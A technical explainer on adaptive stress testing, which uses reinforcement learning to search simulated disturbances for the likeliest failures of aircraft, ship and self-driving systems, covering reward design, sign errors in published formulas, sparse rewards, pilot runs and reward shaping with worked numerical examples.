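# Finding rare failures with sparse rewards: exploration algorithms for adaptive stress testing

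## What adaptive stress testing searches for

Adaptive stress testing (AST) finds failures in automated systems by simulation. An engineer places the system in a simulator and lets a learning algorithm control whatever is random in its surroundings. The algorithm searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes the system fail. The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Others have since applied it to self-driving cars and ships. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm steered other vessels into the path of a ship with automatic collision avoidance.

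The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle or piece of software whose failures the engineer wants to find. The simulator models its environment, such as wind, traffic, pedestrians and errors in the sensor readings. In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator sets how hard the wind blows or when a pedestrian speeds up. In AST, a search algorithm called the *solver* sets these values instead. The values it sets at one time step make up a *disturbance*, which several of the papers call an environment action. A *rollout* is one simulated run, from a starting state until the system fails or time runs out. The *horizon*, T, is the maximum number of time steps in a rollout.

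The engineer also has to define failure as a set E of simulator states. For aircraft, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use the set of states in which two planes are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, put every collision between a car and a pedestrian into E. In two of their three test scenarios, the search returned collisions that were the pedestrian's fault, which gave the car's designer nothing to fix. They suggest narrowing E to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal model of blame.

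Reaching E is often too easy to be interesting. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment: nobody could avoid the crash, and it says little about the system under test. So AST asks for the *likeliest* failure, and for that it needs a model of how probable each disturbance is. Write s_t for the state of the simulator at step t, x_t for the disturbance, and p(x_t | s_t) for the probability that the model assigns to it. If the rollout ends at step n, the problem is

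$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in E.$$

Adaptive stress testing searches the disturbance sequences that end in E for the one whose probabilities have the largest product. The probabilities can be multiplied because Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. The probability model comes from expert judgement or from data, and the sequence is the most likely only according to that model.

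Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate the search for the most likely failure from falsification, which looks for any failure at all, and from failure probability estimation, which estimates how often the system fails overall. An AST result is not an estimate of this overall probability, though it is easily misread as one. Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. But the bound applies to each failure separately, and a thousand distinct failures, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to one in a thousand. The bound also holds only if the solver has found the true maximum, and they warn that AST can settle on a local one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent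 Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lists as a drawback that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, aim to find a likely and instructive failure and do not claim to estimate the total probability.

### The search as a reinforcement learning problem

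The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so trying them all is infeasible. AST instead treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the new state may be partly random, but they depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole rollout. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of algorithms that look for a policy with a high expected return by running rollouts, comparing their returns and shifting towards the choices that led to higher ones.

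Adaptive stress testing reverses the roles used when reinforcement learning trains a controller. The driving software stays fixed and is part of the environment. The agent is the solver, its actions are the disturbances, and it learns to make the software fail.

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises return and nothing else, so the engineer has to write a reward whose highest return belongs to the likeliest failure. The basic AST reward does this with three cases:

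$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the state is in } E \\ -\alpha & \text{if the horizon arrives without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

R_E is zero or a positive bonus; according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), it is generally zero. The number α is a large penalty. The last line is the *likelihood term*, which gives the solver a small penalty for an ordinary disturbance and a large one for an improbable disturbance.

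The logarithm is there because returns are sums and the probability of a trajectory is a product. Take two failures of three steps each. In the first, the disturbances have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, with a product of 0.1. In the second they have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, with a product of 0.0081. The natural logarithms add up to about −2.3 for the first failure and −4.8 for the second, so the likelier failure also has the higher return. This holds for any pair of failures: the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a larger number always has a larger logarithm, and R_E adds the same constant to both sides. (Lee and colleagues credit the "convexity" of the logarithm. That is a slip, since what the argument needs is that the logarithm is increasing.)

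The argument also holds only if every step counts equally. Many reinforcement learning algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Lee and colleagues set theirs to 1, which removes discounting, so that the sum of rewards matches the probability. Some later experiments do discount rewards. With a factor of 0.99, which is common in the self-driving experiments, a disturbance 49 steps ahead counts only about 61 per cent as much as one chosen now, and the discounted sum matches the probability only approximately.

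The penalty α must be large enough that even a very improbable failure scores higher than a rollout with no failure. If α were only 3 in the example above, three ordinary disturbances of probability 0.9 that led to no failure would score −0.3 − 3 = −3.3. This is higher than the −4.8 of the second failure, so the solver would favor the rollout with no failure. The penalty is often written as minus infinity, but implementations use a large finite number because a single non-failing rollout would otherwise make the average return of its batch infinite too. The first self-driving experiments used 10,000, and later ones used 100,000. Neither the penalty nor the likelihood term indicates where E lies, so many papers add a term for how close the rollout came to failure.

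This reward is misprinted in at least one paper, so the signs are worth checking before copying it. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the likelihood term in its equation 3 as −log P. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the extra minus turns a penalty into a bonus that grows as the disturbance gets rarer. The two failures above would score +2.3 and +4.8, and the solver would rank the less likely one higher. The paper's text describes the intended rule correctly, and the reward used in its experiments has the right sign, so the misprint doesn't affect its results. The 2021 paper by Koren and colleagues correctly prints log P.

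The error is common. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* makes it by subtracting a term that it recommends making proportional to log P. Corso and colleagues recast the reward as a cost to be minimised but keep +log p, where the correct term would be −log p. The Go-Explore paper has a similar sign problem in the penalty, which it writes as −α before setting α to −100,000. Read literally, this gives the solver a large reward for finding no failure.

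### What the simulator has to provide

AST treats the simulator as a *black box*. The solver passes inputs in and reads outputs, and needs no access to the code or to the internal variables. Three functions are enough:

- *Initialise* puts the simulator into its starting state. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, let it accept the starting state as an input, so that one solver can train over a whole range of starting positions.
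- *Step* takes a disturbance and advances the simulator by one time step. It returns the probability of the disturbance and a yes-or-no flag for whether the new state is in E. In the version of Lee and colleagues it also returns a *miss distance*, a measure of how close the system came to failing.
- *Is-terminal* returns true once the simulator has reached either E or the horizon.

The reward function sits outside the simulator and works from these outputs alone.

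None of the three functions saves or loads a state halfway through a rollout. This would often be hard to do in large simulators, because each component keeps its own internal memory. Lee and colleagues, for example, received the ACAS X prototype as compiled software that kept hidden state between calls. But if the solver controls everything random in the simulation, the starting state and the list of disturbances so far determine the current state. The solver can therefore return to step 30 of an earlier rollout by initialising the simulator and replaying the same 30 disturbances. This takes 30 simulator steps but requires no knowledge of what the state contains. The list of disturbances can also stand in for the state wherever an algorithm needs one, and an engineer can replay a failure repeatedly to study it. If a noise source lies outside the solver's control, the replay may reach a different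 state.

Lee and colleagues use a variant that is easier to attach to existing software. Their solver passes the simulator a *seed*, a set of integers that starts its random number generator, and the simulator draws the disturbance from the probability model. The programmer only has to expose the seed. The same seed in the same state always gives the same disturbance, so runs can still be replayed. However, neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances, so the solver cannot take a promising disturbance and adjust it slightly.

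Hidden state causes problems for solvers that learn a policy. Sitorus and colleagues built their ship simulation from separate modules that reveal only some of their variables, so different underlying states can produce the same visible readings. Because a policy based only on the current readings may then choose poor disturbances, they treat the task as a *partially observable* Markov decision process and use a neural network with memory, which bases each disturbance on the history of the rollout. They present the AST objective and basic reward in much the form given above, but their experiments use a different reward, which guides the other ships towards an interception and discourages abrupt changes of trajectory.

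### The crosswalk scenario

Most published comparisons between solvers use one small test problem, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues designed to be as simple as possible. A car travels at about 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second) towards a marked crosswalk that a pedestrian is crossing. The neighbourhood road has one lane in each direction and no other traffic. E contains the states in which the car hits the pedestrian.

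The system under test is a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following a lane. The original model computes the car's acceleration from its target speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the difference in their speeds. The modified version treats the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front. A person crossing the road hardly moves along it, so the car brakes hard, as it would for an almost stationary vehicle. But the model ignores pedestrians outside the road, so someone who steps quickly off the kerb leaves the car very little time to react. Its designers say that it is not a safe driver and was never meant to be one. Finding its failures tests the solver and provides no evidence about commercial driving software.

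At each time step the solver picks the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Each of these has a value in two directions, so the solver picks six numbers per step and 300 in a 50-step rollout. That is few compared with real simulators, but far too many to search exhaustively. A smoothing filter processes the noisy measurements before they reach the driver model.

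The probability model for these six numbers is a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are exact. The variances are 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for everything else. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues leave to future work a more realistic model in which the pedestrian's behaviour depends on attention or on the car's position.

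Acceleration and noise take continuous values in this model, so p is a probability *density*, which can exceed one. With these variances, the average disturbance has a density of about 13, whose logarithm is about +2.5, so a rollout would collect reward simply by going on longer. To avoid this, the crosswalk papers replace the logarithm with the *Mahalanobis distance*, M, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value in units of its modelled spread. M is zero for the average disturbance. The reward at each step is −log(1 + M) in the first paper and −M in the later ones.

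For a single disturbance, the replacement preserves the ranking, since a larger distance always means a lower density. Over a whole rollout the ranking can change, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the *square* of the distance. Suppose one rollout has a disturbance at distance 4 followed by three at distance 0, and another has four disturbances at distance 1.5. The distances add up to 4 and 6, so the first rollout gets the higher reward under −M. The halved squares add up to 8 and 4.5, so the second is about 33 times as likely under the Gaussian model. The "most likely" failure reported in a crosswalk experiment is therefore the best one by this proxy, which favours a few sharp disturbances over many mild ones.

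The details also vary from paper to paper. The car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk in one description and 55 in another. The pedestrian may start 2, 4 or 6 metres from the centre of the car's lane. The Go-Explore paper runs some rollouts as 50 steps of 0.1 seconds and others as 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, which requires twice as many decisions for the same five seconds of traffic. Each of these settings changes how hard a collision is to find, so comparing simulator step counts across papers means little unless the settings match.

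## Measuring how sparse the failure signal is

A solver can learn to cause failures only if some of its rollouts fail or the reward distinguishes those that came close. It therefore helps to measure how often the scenario fails under random disturbances before choosing a solver. A few thousand random rollouts take far less compute than training a solver that never finds a failure.

### The cost of blind search

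Blind search draws every disturbance at random from the probability model. Suppose a failure needs k particular disturbances at particular steps, and each has probability q of coming up at its step. If the draws are independent, one rollout contains all of them with probability q^k, so the first failure takes on average

$$\frac{1}{q^k} = q^{-k} \ \text{rollouts}.$$

With q = 0.1 and k = 5, a search needs 100,000 rollouts on average to find a failure, or 5 million simulator steps at 50 steps per rollout. About 37 per cent of searches would find nothing in 100,000 rollouts, and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure takes about 300,000. Each further disturbance that the failure needs multiplies these rollout and step counts by ten.

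The exact timing may not matter. If the five disturbances must come in a row but can begin anywhere, a 50-step rollout has 46 possible starting points, and the average number of rollouts needed falls to no less than about 2,200. This is a reduction by a factor of at most 46, and the number of rollouts needed still grows exponentially with k.

Salimans and Chen (2018) make the same argument about a video game in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, go down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of making each of these five moves, and random button presses get it about once in half a million steps. For a toy problem with N states, where one of two actions at each state ends the attempt, they estimate that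 random search takes on the order of 2^N steps.

The simulator's time step has a large effect on k. Suppose an engineer halves it from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds. The pedestrian must still accelerate for half a second to step in front of the car, so each of the five disturbances now has to last two steps, and k becomes 10. If q stays at 0.1, blind search needs 10^10 rollouts of 100 steps, or 10^12 simulator steps, which is 200,000 times as many as before for the same traffic.

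A Gaussian disturbance model behaves similarly. If the variance per step stays fixed while the number of steps doubles, the average acceleration over the half second has half the variance, because independent draws partly cancel out. The probability of a large average then falls to roughly its square, so the finer simulation models a calmer pedestrian. The engineer can avoid this by holding each disturbance for two simulator steps, which brings k back to 5, or by using a model in which neighbouring disturbances are correlated.

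### How rare failures are in driving

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of q^k for a competent system. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a car driving 400 metres along a two-lane highway, with surrounding traffic modelled on real driving data. They ran about 234 million rollouts and measured a crash rate of 1.58 × 10^-7, or one crash in about 6.3 million rollouts. That rate implies about 37 crashes in the experiment.

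The crash rate depends heavily on the scenario. Feng and colleagues needed about 190 million ordinary rollouts to estimate it to a fixed relative precision on the highway, but only 8.9 million at a busy roundabout. The number needed is inversely proportional to the crash rate, so crashes were about 21 times as common at the roundabout, where they occurred in roughly one in 300,000 rollouts.

Crashes also get rarer as systems improve. According to Feng and colleagues, the average American driver has 1.9 crashes per million miles. Koren (2021), in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, cites experts who think self-driving cars will not be safe enough until they crash only once in a billion miles. Even human drivers average about 100 million miles per fatality, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

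All of these rates describe ordinary driving, but an engineer running AST can start every rollout at a dangerous moment. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at the self-driving company Waymo for difficult situations, such as construction zones, debris and cars cutting in. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human review reduced the share to 0.03 per cent. These situations are difficult, but they are not failures. If all the crashes in the highway simulation came from an equally small share of the driving, starting every rollout there would raise the crash rate about 3,300-fold, to roughly one crash in 1,900 rollouts. This indicates only the scale of the effect, because the figures come from different data, but it suggests that a well-chosen starting state can make an impractical blind search feasible, though it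 would still need many rollouts.

Near misses happen a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, according to Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles (University of Michigan Engineering, *Self-driving cars*, 2026). If that ratio held in the highway simulation, a near miss would occur about once in 6,300 rollouts.

### Two faults in the reward

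A *sparse* reward gives the solver a signal only on the rare rollouts that succeed. A *deceptive* reward leads the solver away from the goal. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) illustrates both with a robot looking for a coffee machine. A reward for reaching the machine is sparse, because the robot may need many correct moves before it gets any reward. A reward for being close to the machine is denser, but it can lead the robot into a dead end on the wrong side of a wall.

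The basic AST reward is sparse because every rollout that reaches the horizon without a failure gets the same terminal penalty, −α, whether the car missed the pedestrian by a centimetre or by twenty metres. It can also be deceptive, because only the likelihood term distinguishes those rollouts, and that term favours average disturbances.

Sparsity alone can stop a solver from learning. Feng and colleagues trained one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to control the eight vehicles nearest the car. The reward was +20 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with no likelihood term that could have misdirected the training. Training made no progress from the start. They found that 80.5 per cent of the rollouts contained no moment when a crash was a real possibility, and that such uneventful moments made up 99.3 per cent of all steps.

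Rewards are similarly rare in some robotics tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues ran PPO for a billion frames on a simulated arm that had to put an object on a shelf, and it never received a reward. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a success-only reward gave an average success rate of 1.4 per cent over ten robot-hand tasks, and the rate rounded to zero on five of them. These results are weak evidence of the rates to expect in AST, but they show that the problem can persist even with a large training budget.

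In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) prove that the rarity of informative events raises the variance of policy-gradient estimates. A policy-gradient solver uses a batch of rollouts to estimate which change to its policy would raise the expected return. Liu and Feng define *rarity* as r = −log₁₀ p, where p is the share of informative events in the data. The usual estimate uses all the data, and its variance is at least 10^r times that of an estimate that sets the contribution of uninformative data to zero. If one event in 100,000 is informative, the variance is at least 100,000 times as large.

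The theorem assumes that uninformative data contribute nothing to the gradient *on average*, so they add noise but no bias. It also assumes that the typical size of a gradient sample does not depend on whether the event is informative, which Liu and Feng expect to hold roughly at the start of training. The first assumption is reasonable for a reward of +20 or 0. It does not hold once the AST likelihood term is included, because ordinary rollouts then have their own gradient, which points consistently towards average disturbances.

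### A policy update without any failures

Suppose two crosswalk rollouts of 50 steps both end without a collision, so each receives the same penalty of α = 100,000. The reward at each step is −M, the negative Mahalanobis distance. If M averages 2 in the first rollout and 4 in the second, the returns are −100,100 and −100,200, and the difference comes entirely from this likelihood term.

A policy-gradient solver subtracts a baseline from each return. Here the baseline is the batch average, −100,150. The difference, called the *advantage*, is +50 for the first rollout and −50 for the second, so the penalty has cancelled out. The solver then makes the disturbances of the first rollout more probable and those of the second less probable.

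A simplified solver shows the size of the effect. It draws one number x at the start of each rollout and holds that disturbance for all 50 steps. It draws x from a bell curve with mean m = 3 and standard deviation 1, measured in units of modelled spread, so that x = 0 is the average disturbance. The two rollouts above had x = 2 and x = 4. For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability of x is x − m. Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which turns them into +1 and −1. The estimated gradient is then

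$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(+1)(2-3) + (-1)(4-3)\big] = -1.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean drops from 3 to 2.9. If the car hits the pedestrian only when x is above 7.27, the probability of a collision at m = 3 is about one in 100,000. The update made rollouts like x = 4 less likely, even though they are nearer to a collision. Ten updates of this size lower the mean to 2, where the probability of a collision is about one in 14 million.

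More data would not help here, because the exact gradient, averaged over unlimited rollouts, also points away from failure. At m = 3, increasing the mean by a small amount δ adds about 50δ in likelihood penalties. It also makes collisions slightly more probable, but even with α at 100,000, the expected gain is only about 4.5δ.

A much larger penalty would reverse the exact gradient and remove the deception from the objective, but the solver would still have nothing to learn from until it sampled a failure. With α at 10 million, the gain would be about 450δ, well above the decrease it has to offset. But a batch of 100 rollouts would still contain a collision only about once in a thousand updates, and in all the other batches α would cancel as before.

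In a batch with one failure and 99 ordinary rollouts, the failure has an advantage of about +10 after scaling and each of the others has about −0.1, so the failure dominates the update. The deception therefore does most of its harm before the first failure, by steadily making that failure less likely.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trap for a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors, where finding a survivor is a sparse reward. If the designer adds a penalty for damage to the robot, the robot may learn not to explore, because it will be damaged long before it finds a survivor. The paper reports a real instance in the video game Pitfall, which has only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. The AST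 equivalent is a pedestrian who crosses at a steady pace in front of a car with perfect sensors.

Some systems fail under nearly average disturbances, and in these the likelihood term guides the solver toward failures rather than away from them. These systems also fail often in random rollouts, so a pilot run will reveal them.

### Running a pilot

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends diagnosing an exploration failure before changing the algorithm, starting with whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward. For AST, this means checking whether random disturbances ever cause a failure. A pilot can test this as follows.

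1. Write one failure by hand, using whatever disturbances it takes, and check that the simulator flags it. This is the textbook's "scripted expert" test, and it catches a wrong definition of E or a broken interface.
2. Run perhaps 10,000 rollouts with disturbances drawn from the probability model. An untrained solver's policy is no substitute, since its disturbances may be much larger or smaller than the model's. Count the failures, and record how close each of the other rollouts came. Fix the definition of a near miss in advance, for example a gap of less than one metre.
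3. Split every return G into a terminal part T, which is 0 for a failure and −α otherwise, and a likelihood part L, the sum of the per-step penalties. Compute the variance of each.
4. Repeat the run from an easier starting state, and then with a longer horizon.

The variance of the returns splits as

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(L) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(T, L), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(T) = \alpha^2 p(1-p),$$

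where p is the share of rollouts that failed. In the crosswalk scenario the likelihood part is easy to predict. For six Gaussian numbers, M averages about 2.35, so a non-failing rollout of 50 steps should return about −100,118, give or take 5. A pilot that lands far from this probably has a mistake in its covariance matrix. The variance of L is about 24. With α at 100,000, a single failure in 10,000 rollouts gives T a variance of about one million. Without any failures it is exactly zero.

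With a penalty this large, the variance split over the whole pilot gives little information beyond the number of failures. It is more informative over batches of the size the solver will train on. If one rollout in 1,000 fails and a batch holds 100 rollouts, about 90 per cent of batches contain no failure. In those batches, all of the variance comes from the likelihood term, and every update is like the one worked out above.

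If most batches contain a failure, the reward is not especially sparse, and an ordinary tree search or policy-gradient solver can use it to guide the search. Random sampling already finds failures here, so the solver is useful for finding more likely ones. If failures occur but most batches have none, larger batches help, and so does a reward for coming close to failure. Keeping the recorded failures is also useful, because the backward algorithm can start from them.

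A pilot with no failures needs more careful interpretation, since 10,000 clean rollouts are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. The record of near misses can help indicate whether a distance-to-failure reward would be useful. Such a reward could guide the solver if some rollouts came much closer to failure than others, but it would provide little guidance at first if they all missed by about the same margin.

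The easier starting state, such as a pedestrian closer to the car's lane in the crosswalk scenario, helps locate the difficulty. If failures now appear, the simulator and the definition of E are working, and the original start probably needs too long a sequence of unusual disturbances. If there are still none, the disturbance model may be too narrow. Doubling its standard deviations is a quick test. This raises the probability that a Gaussian draw lands more than three of the original standard deviations above its mean from 0.0013 to 0.067. If a failure requires five such draws, it becomes about 300 million times more likely. Failures that appear only in this wider run are real but very improbable under the original model.

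Logging both the requested and the applied disturbance is also worthwhile because it shows whether the simulator clips extreme values. According to the textbook, clipping can turn different proposed actions into the same executed action, so that an agent seems to explore when it does not. Clipping also distorts the reward in AST. If the simulator caps the pedestrian's acceleration, requesting twice the cap has the same effect as requesting the cap but incurs a larger likelihood penalty.

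Lengthening the horizon shows whether rollouts end too early. A car that starts 55 metres from the crosswalk at 11.17 metres per second needs 4.9 seconds to get there. With a five-second horizon, a little braking can delay the car enough that the rollout ends before a collision can happen. If failures appear once the horizon is longer, the old one was too short. If the failure rate grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, failures can probably begin at any moment. If the failure rate stays the same, the dangerous part of the encounter was already over, and the extra steps only add computation. A longer horizon also allows more steps between a failure and the early disturbances that may have caused it. The textbook gives the effective horizon of a discounted reward as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, so a failure near the end of a 200-step rollout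 would carry little weight in evaluating the choices made at the beginning.

The hardest case is a pilot with no failures and no useful differences in how close the rollouts came to failure, even from easier starts. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which deals with almost flawless systems, recommends spreading test cases evenly over the input space when nobody knows where the failures lie. In AST, the engineer could spread starting states evenly and run a small pilot from each. This is not guaranteed to find anything, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that systematic exploration under sparse rewards "remains poorly understood".

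## Writing a distance-to-failure reward

A distance-to-failure reward lets the solver learn before it has caused any failure. It replaces the flat penalty for a non-failing rollout with one that shrinks as the rollout gets closer to E. The engineer writes this term by hand, and a bad one can steer the search away from failures or change which failure scores highest.

### Published versions

Lee and colleagues keep the basic AST reward but replace the flat penalty α with the miss distance d, so a rollout that ends outside E receives a reward of −d.

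In the aircraft tests, d is the distance of closest approach, the smallest straight-line distance between the planes during the encounter. Where no sensible distance exists, a large negative constant replaces −d, which is the flat penalty again. All failures earn the same R_E, regardless of severity.

The crosswalk papers keep a flat penalty and add a distance to it. In the first of them, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues give a rollout without a collision

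$$-10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance},$$

where the distance runs from the car to the closest pedestrian at the end of the rollout. Ending 3 metres apart costs 13,000 and ending 20 metres apart costs 30,000. They credit this term with faster convergence, but their paper includes no run without it.

Later papers write the penalty as −α − β × distance, and the intended crosswalk penalty is −100,000 − 10,000 × distance. The sign slip in the Go-Explore paper affects both constants, setting α to −100,000 and β to −10,000, and the 2019 paper by Koren and Kochenderfer has the same values. With them, a rollout that ends with the pedestrian 20 metres from the car would earn +300,000. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* has the same slip for the crosswalk, but it uses the formula with positive values, 10,000 for α and 1,000 for β, for a task in which a controller balances a pole on a cart.

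The Go-Explore paper is also inconsistent about the size of β. For its easy scenario, the only one with a distance term, the table of settings gives 1,000 and the text gives −10,000. Even with the sign corrected, each metre could change the reward by 1,000 or 10,000, so anyone reproducing the experiment should try both values.

### When the most likely failure stays optimal

Let L(x) be the sum of the step rewards for a disturbance sequence x. A failing rollout returns R_E + L(x), and a non-failing one returns L(x) − α − βd(x). If x* is the failure with the highest L, it has the highest return of all rollouts when

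$$R_E + L(x^*) > \max_{x \text{ not failing}} \big[L(x) - \alpha - \beta d(x)\big].$$

In other words, at least one failure must score higher than every non-failing rollout. All failures receive the same R_E and no distance penalty, so their ranking depends only on L. β can therefore change how quickly the solver finds a failure, but not which failure is best.

The condition is easy to check if the step rewards are never positive, as with the negative Mahalanobis distance, −M. Every rollout that doesn't fail then scores at most −α. With R_E at zero, α only has to exceed the summed Mahalanobis distance of the most likely failure. No known failure has a smaller sum than that, so it is enough to set α above the sum for any one of them. In three crosswalk case studies from 2021, Koren and colleagues found failures with returns between about −730 and −820. For these, a penalty of 1,000 would have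 been enough, which is a hundredth of the usual 100,000.

A distance penalty without α can violate the condition. Suppose β is 1,000 and the car stops one centimetre short of the pedestrian, which gives a penalty of 10. If the disturbances' distances sum to 20 in this near miss and 35 in the most likely collision, the total reward is −30 for the near miss and −35 for the collision, so the solver would choose the near miss.

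Lee and colleagues have no separate α, and they require the gap between R_E and −d to be "sufficiently large". Whether the gap is large enough depends on the unit of distance. Planes outside E are always at least 100 feet apart, so the penalty is at least 100 if d is in feet. One of their failures has a probability density of 5.3 × 10^-18, whose logarithm is about −40. To outscore it, a non-failing encounter would need a log-density above +60. In nautical miles, the penalty for the same 100 feet would be only 0.016, and a non-failing encounter at that distance could outscore the failure if it were about 2 per cent more likely.

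Their method for comparing two systems doesn't meet the condition. It looks for encounters in which a new system fails and an older one does not, and its reward adds the older system's miss distance as a bonus. That bonus remains in the return after the new system has failed. With distances in feet, an extra 100 feet between the older system's planes adds as much to the return as making the encounter e^100 times as likely. The method may therefore not find the most likely encounter of this kind, although likelihood is its stated secondary objective.

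Discounting weakens the terminal penalty too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100,000 at the end of a 1,000-step rollout shrinks to about 4.4 when discounted to the start. A solver could then score better by never finding a failure than by choosing a few unusual disturbances early.

Even when the condition holds, it only identifies the best single sequence. A policy-gradient solver instead maximises the average return of a policy with random noise. If one rollout in 1,000 fails to produce a collision, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the average by 100. The solver may then favour less likely disturbances that cause a collision more reliably. Saving the best rollout as well as the final policy reduces this problem.

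### Rewards at every step

A terminal penalty arrives once per rollout and doesn't show which of the 50 disturbances brought the pedestrian closer. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* therefore allows an optional heuristic, ηh(s), at every step, and *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes the same term. But failing rollouts also collect this reward, so it can change which failure has the highest total reward.

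Suppose the solver receives a penalty of 1 per metre of distance at each step. One failure takes 30 steps at an average distance of 20 metres and has a likelihood sum of −10. Another takes 30 steps at an average of 10 metres and has a likelihood sum of −20. Their returns are −610 and −320, so the less likely failure has the higher return. The penalty also favours quick failures, because every extra step adds to it.

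Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid such changes. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, starts from any function Φ of the state, called the potential. For each transition from s to s′, the engineer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the solver's discount factor. They proved that the optimal policies are the same with and without F. They also proved a converse: for any added reward that does not have this form, there is some decision process in which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it.

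The proof relies on the intermediate terms cancelling when the added rewards are summed. Without discounting, the sum over n steps is Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). For rollouts that end, the theorem requires the potential to be zero after the end, so the sum is −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every rollout from a given start.

A natural choice in AST is Φ = −d. If one non-failing rollout passes through distances of 20, 12, 5 and 8 metres and another through 20, 12, 5 and 3, the step rewards are +8, +7 and −3 in the first and +8, +7 and +2 in the second, for totals of 12 and 17. If the engineer leaves the final potential at −d, the solver receives the terminal distance penalty spread over the steps, plus a constant 20. The theorem then does not apply, so the most likely failure stays optimal only under the condition on α.

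Setting the final potential to zero adds 8 to the first total and 3 to the second, so both become 20. The theorem now applies, but the totals no longer distinguish the nearer miss from the wider one. A solver that ranks whole rollouts by their undiscounted return would learn nothing from this shaping, though it can still help a solver that estimates the value of intermediate states. The instalments are usually more useful for finding a first failure, since their totals still rank the rollouts that miss.

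### Scoring the likelihood of a disturbance

The distance term determines which non-failing rollouts look promising, and the likelihood term determines which failure gets the highest reward. The crosswalk papers use two stand-ins for likelihood, −M and −log(1 + M), which can rank rollouts differently from each other and from the Gaussian model. For example, suppose one rollout has one disturbance at Mahalanobis distance 4 and three at 0, and another has four disturbances at distance 1. Summed over the disturbances, −M scores the two equally, −log(1 + M) favors the first, and the Gaussian log-likelihood favors the second.

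| Step reward | One at distance 4 | Four at distance 1 | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −M | −4 | −4 | Tie |
| −log(1 + M) | −1.61 | −2.77 | One at distance 4 |
| −M²/2 (Gaussian) | −8 | −2 | Four at distance 1 |

Under the Gaussian model, the four small disturbances are e^6, or about 400, times as likely as the single large one. The reward −log(1 + M) reverses this order, so it gives a higher score to a pedestrian who walks normally and then lunges violently once than to one who gradually drifts off course. An engineer might conclude that only lunges threaten the car, even though the choice of reward produced that pattern.

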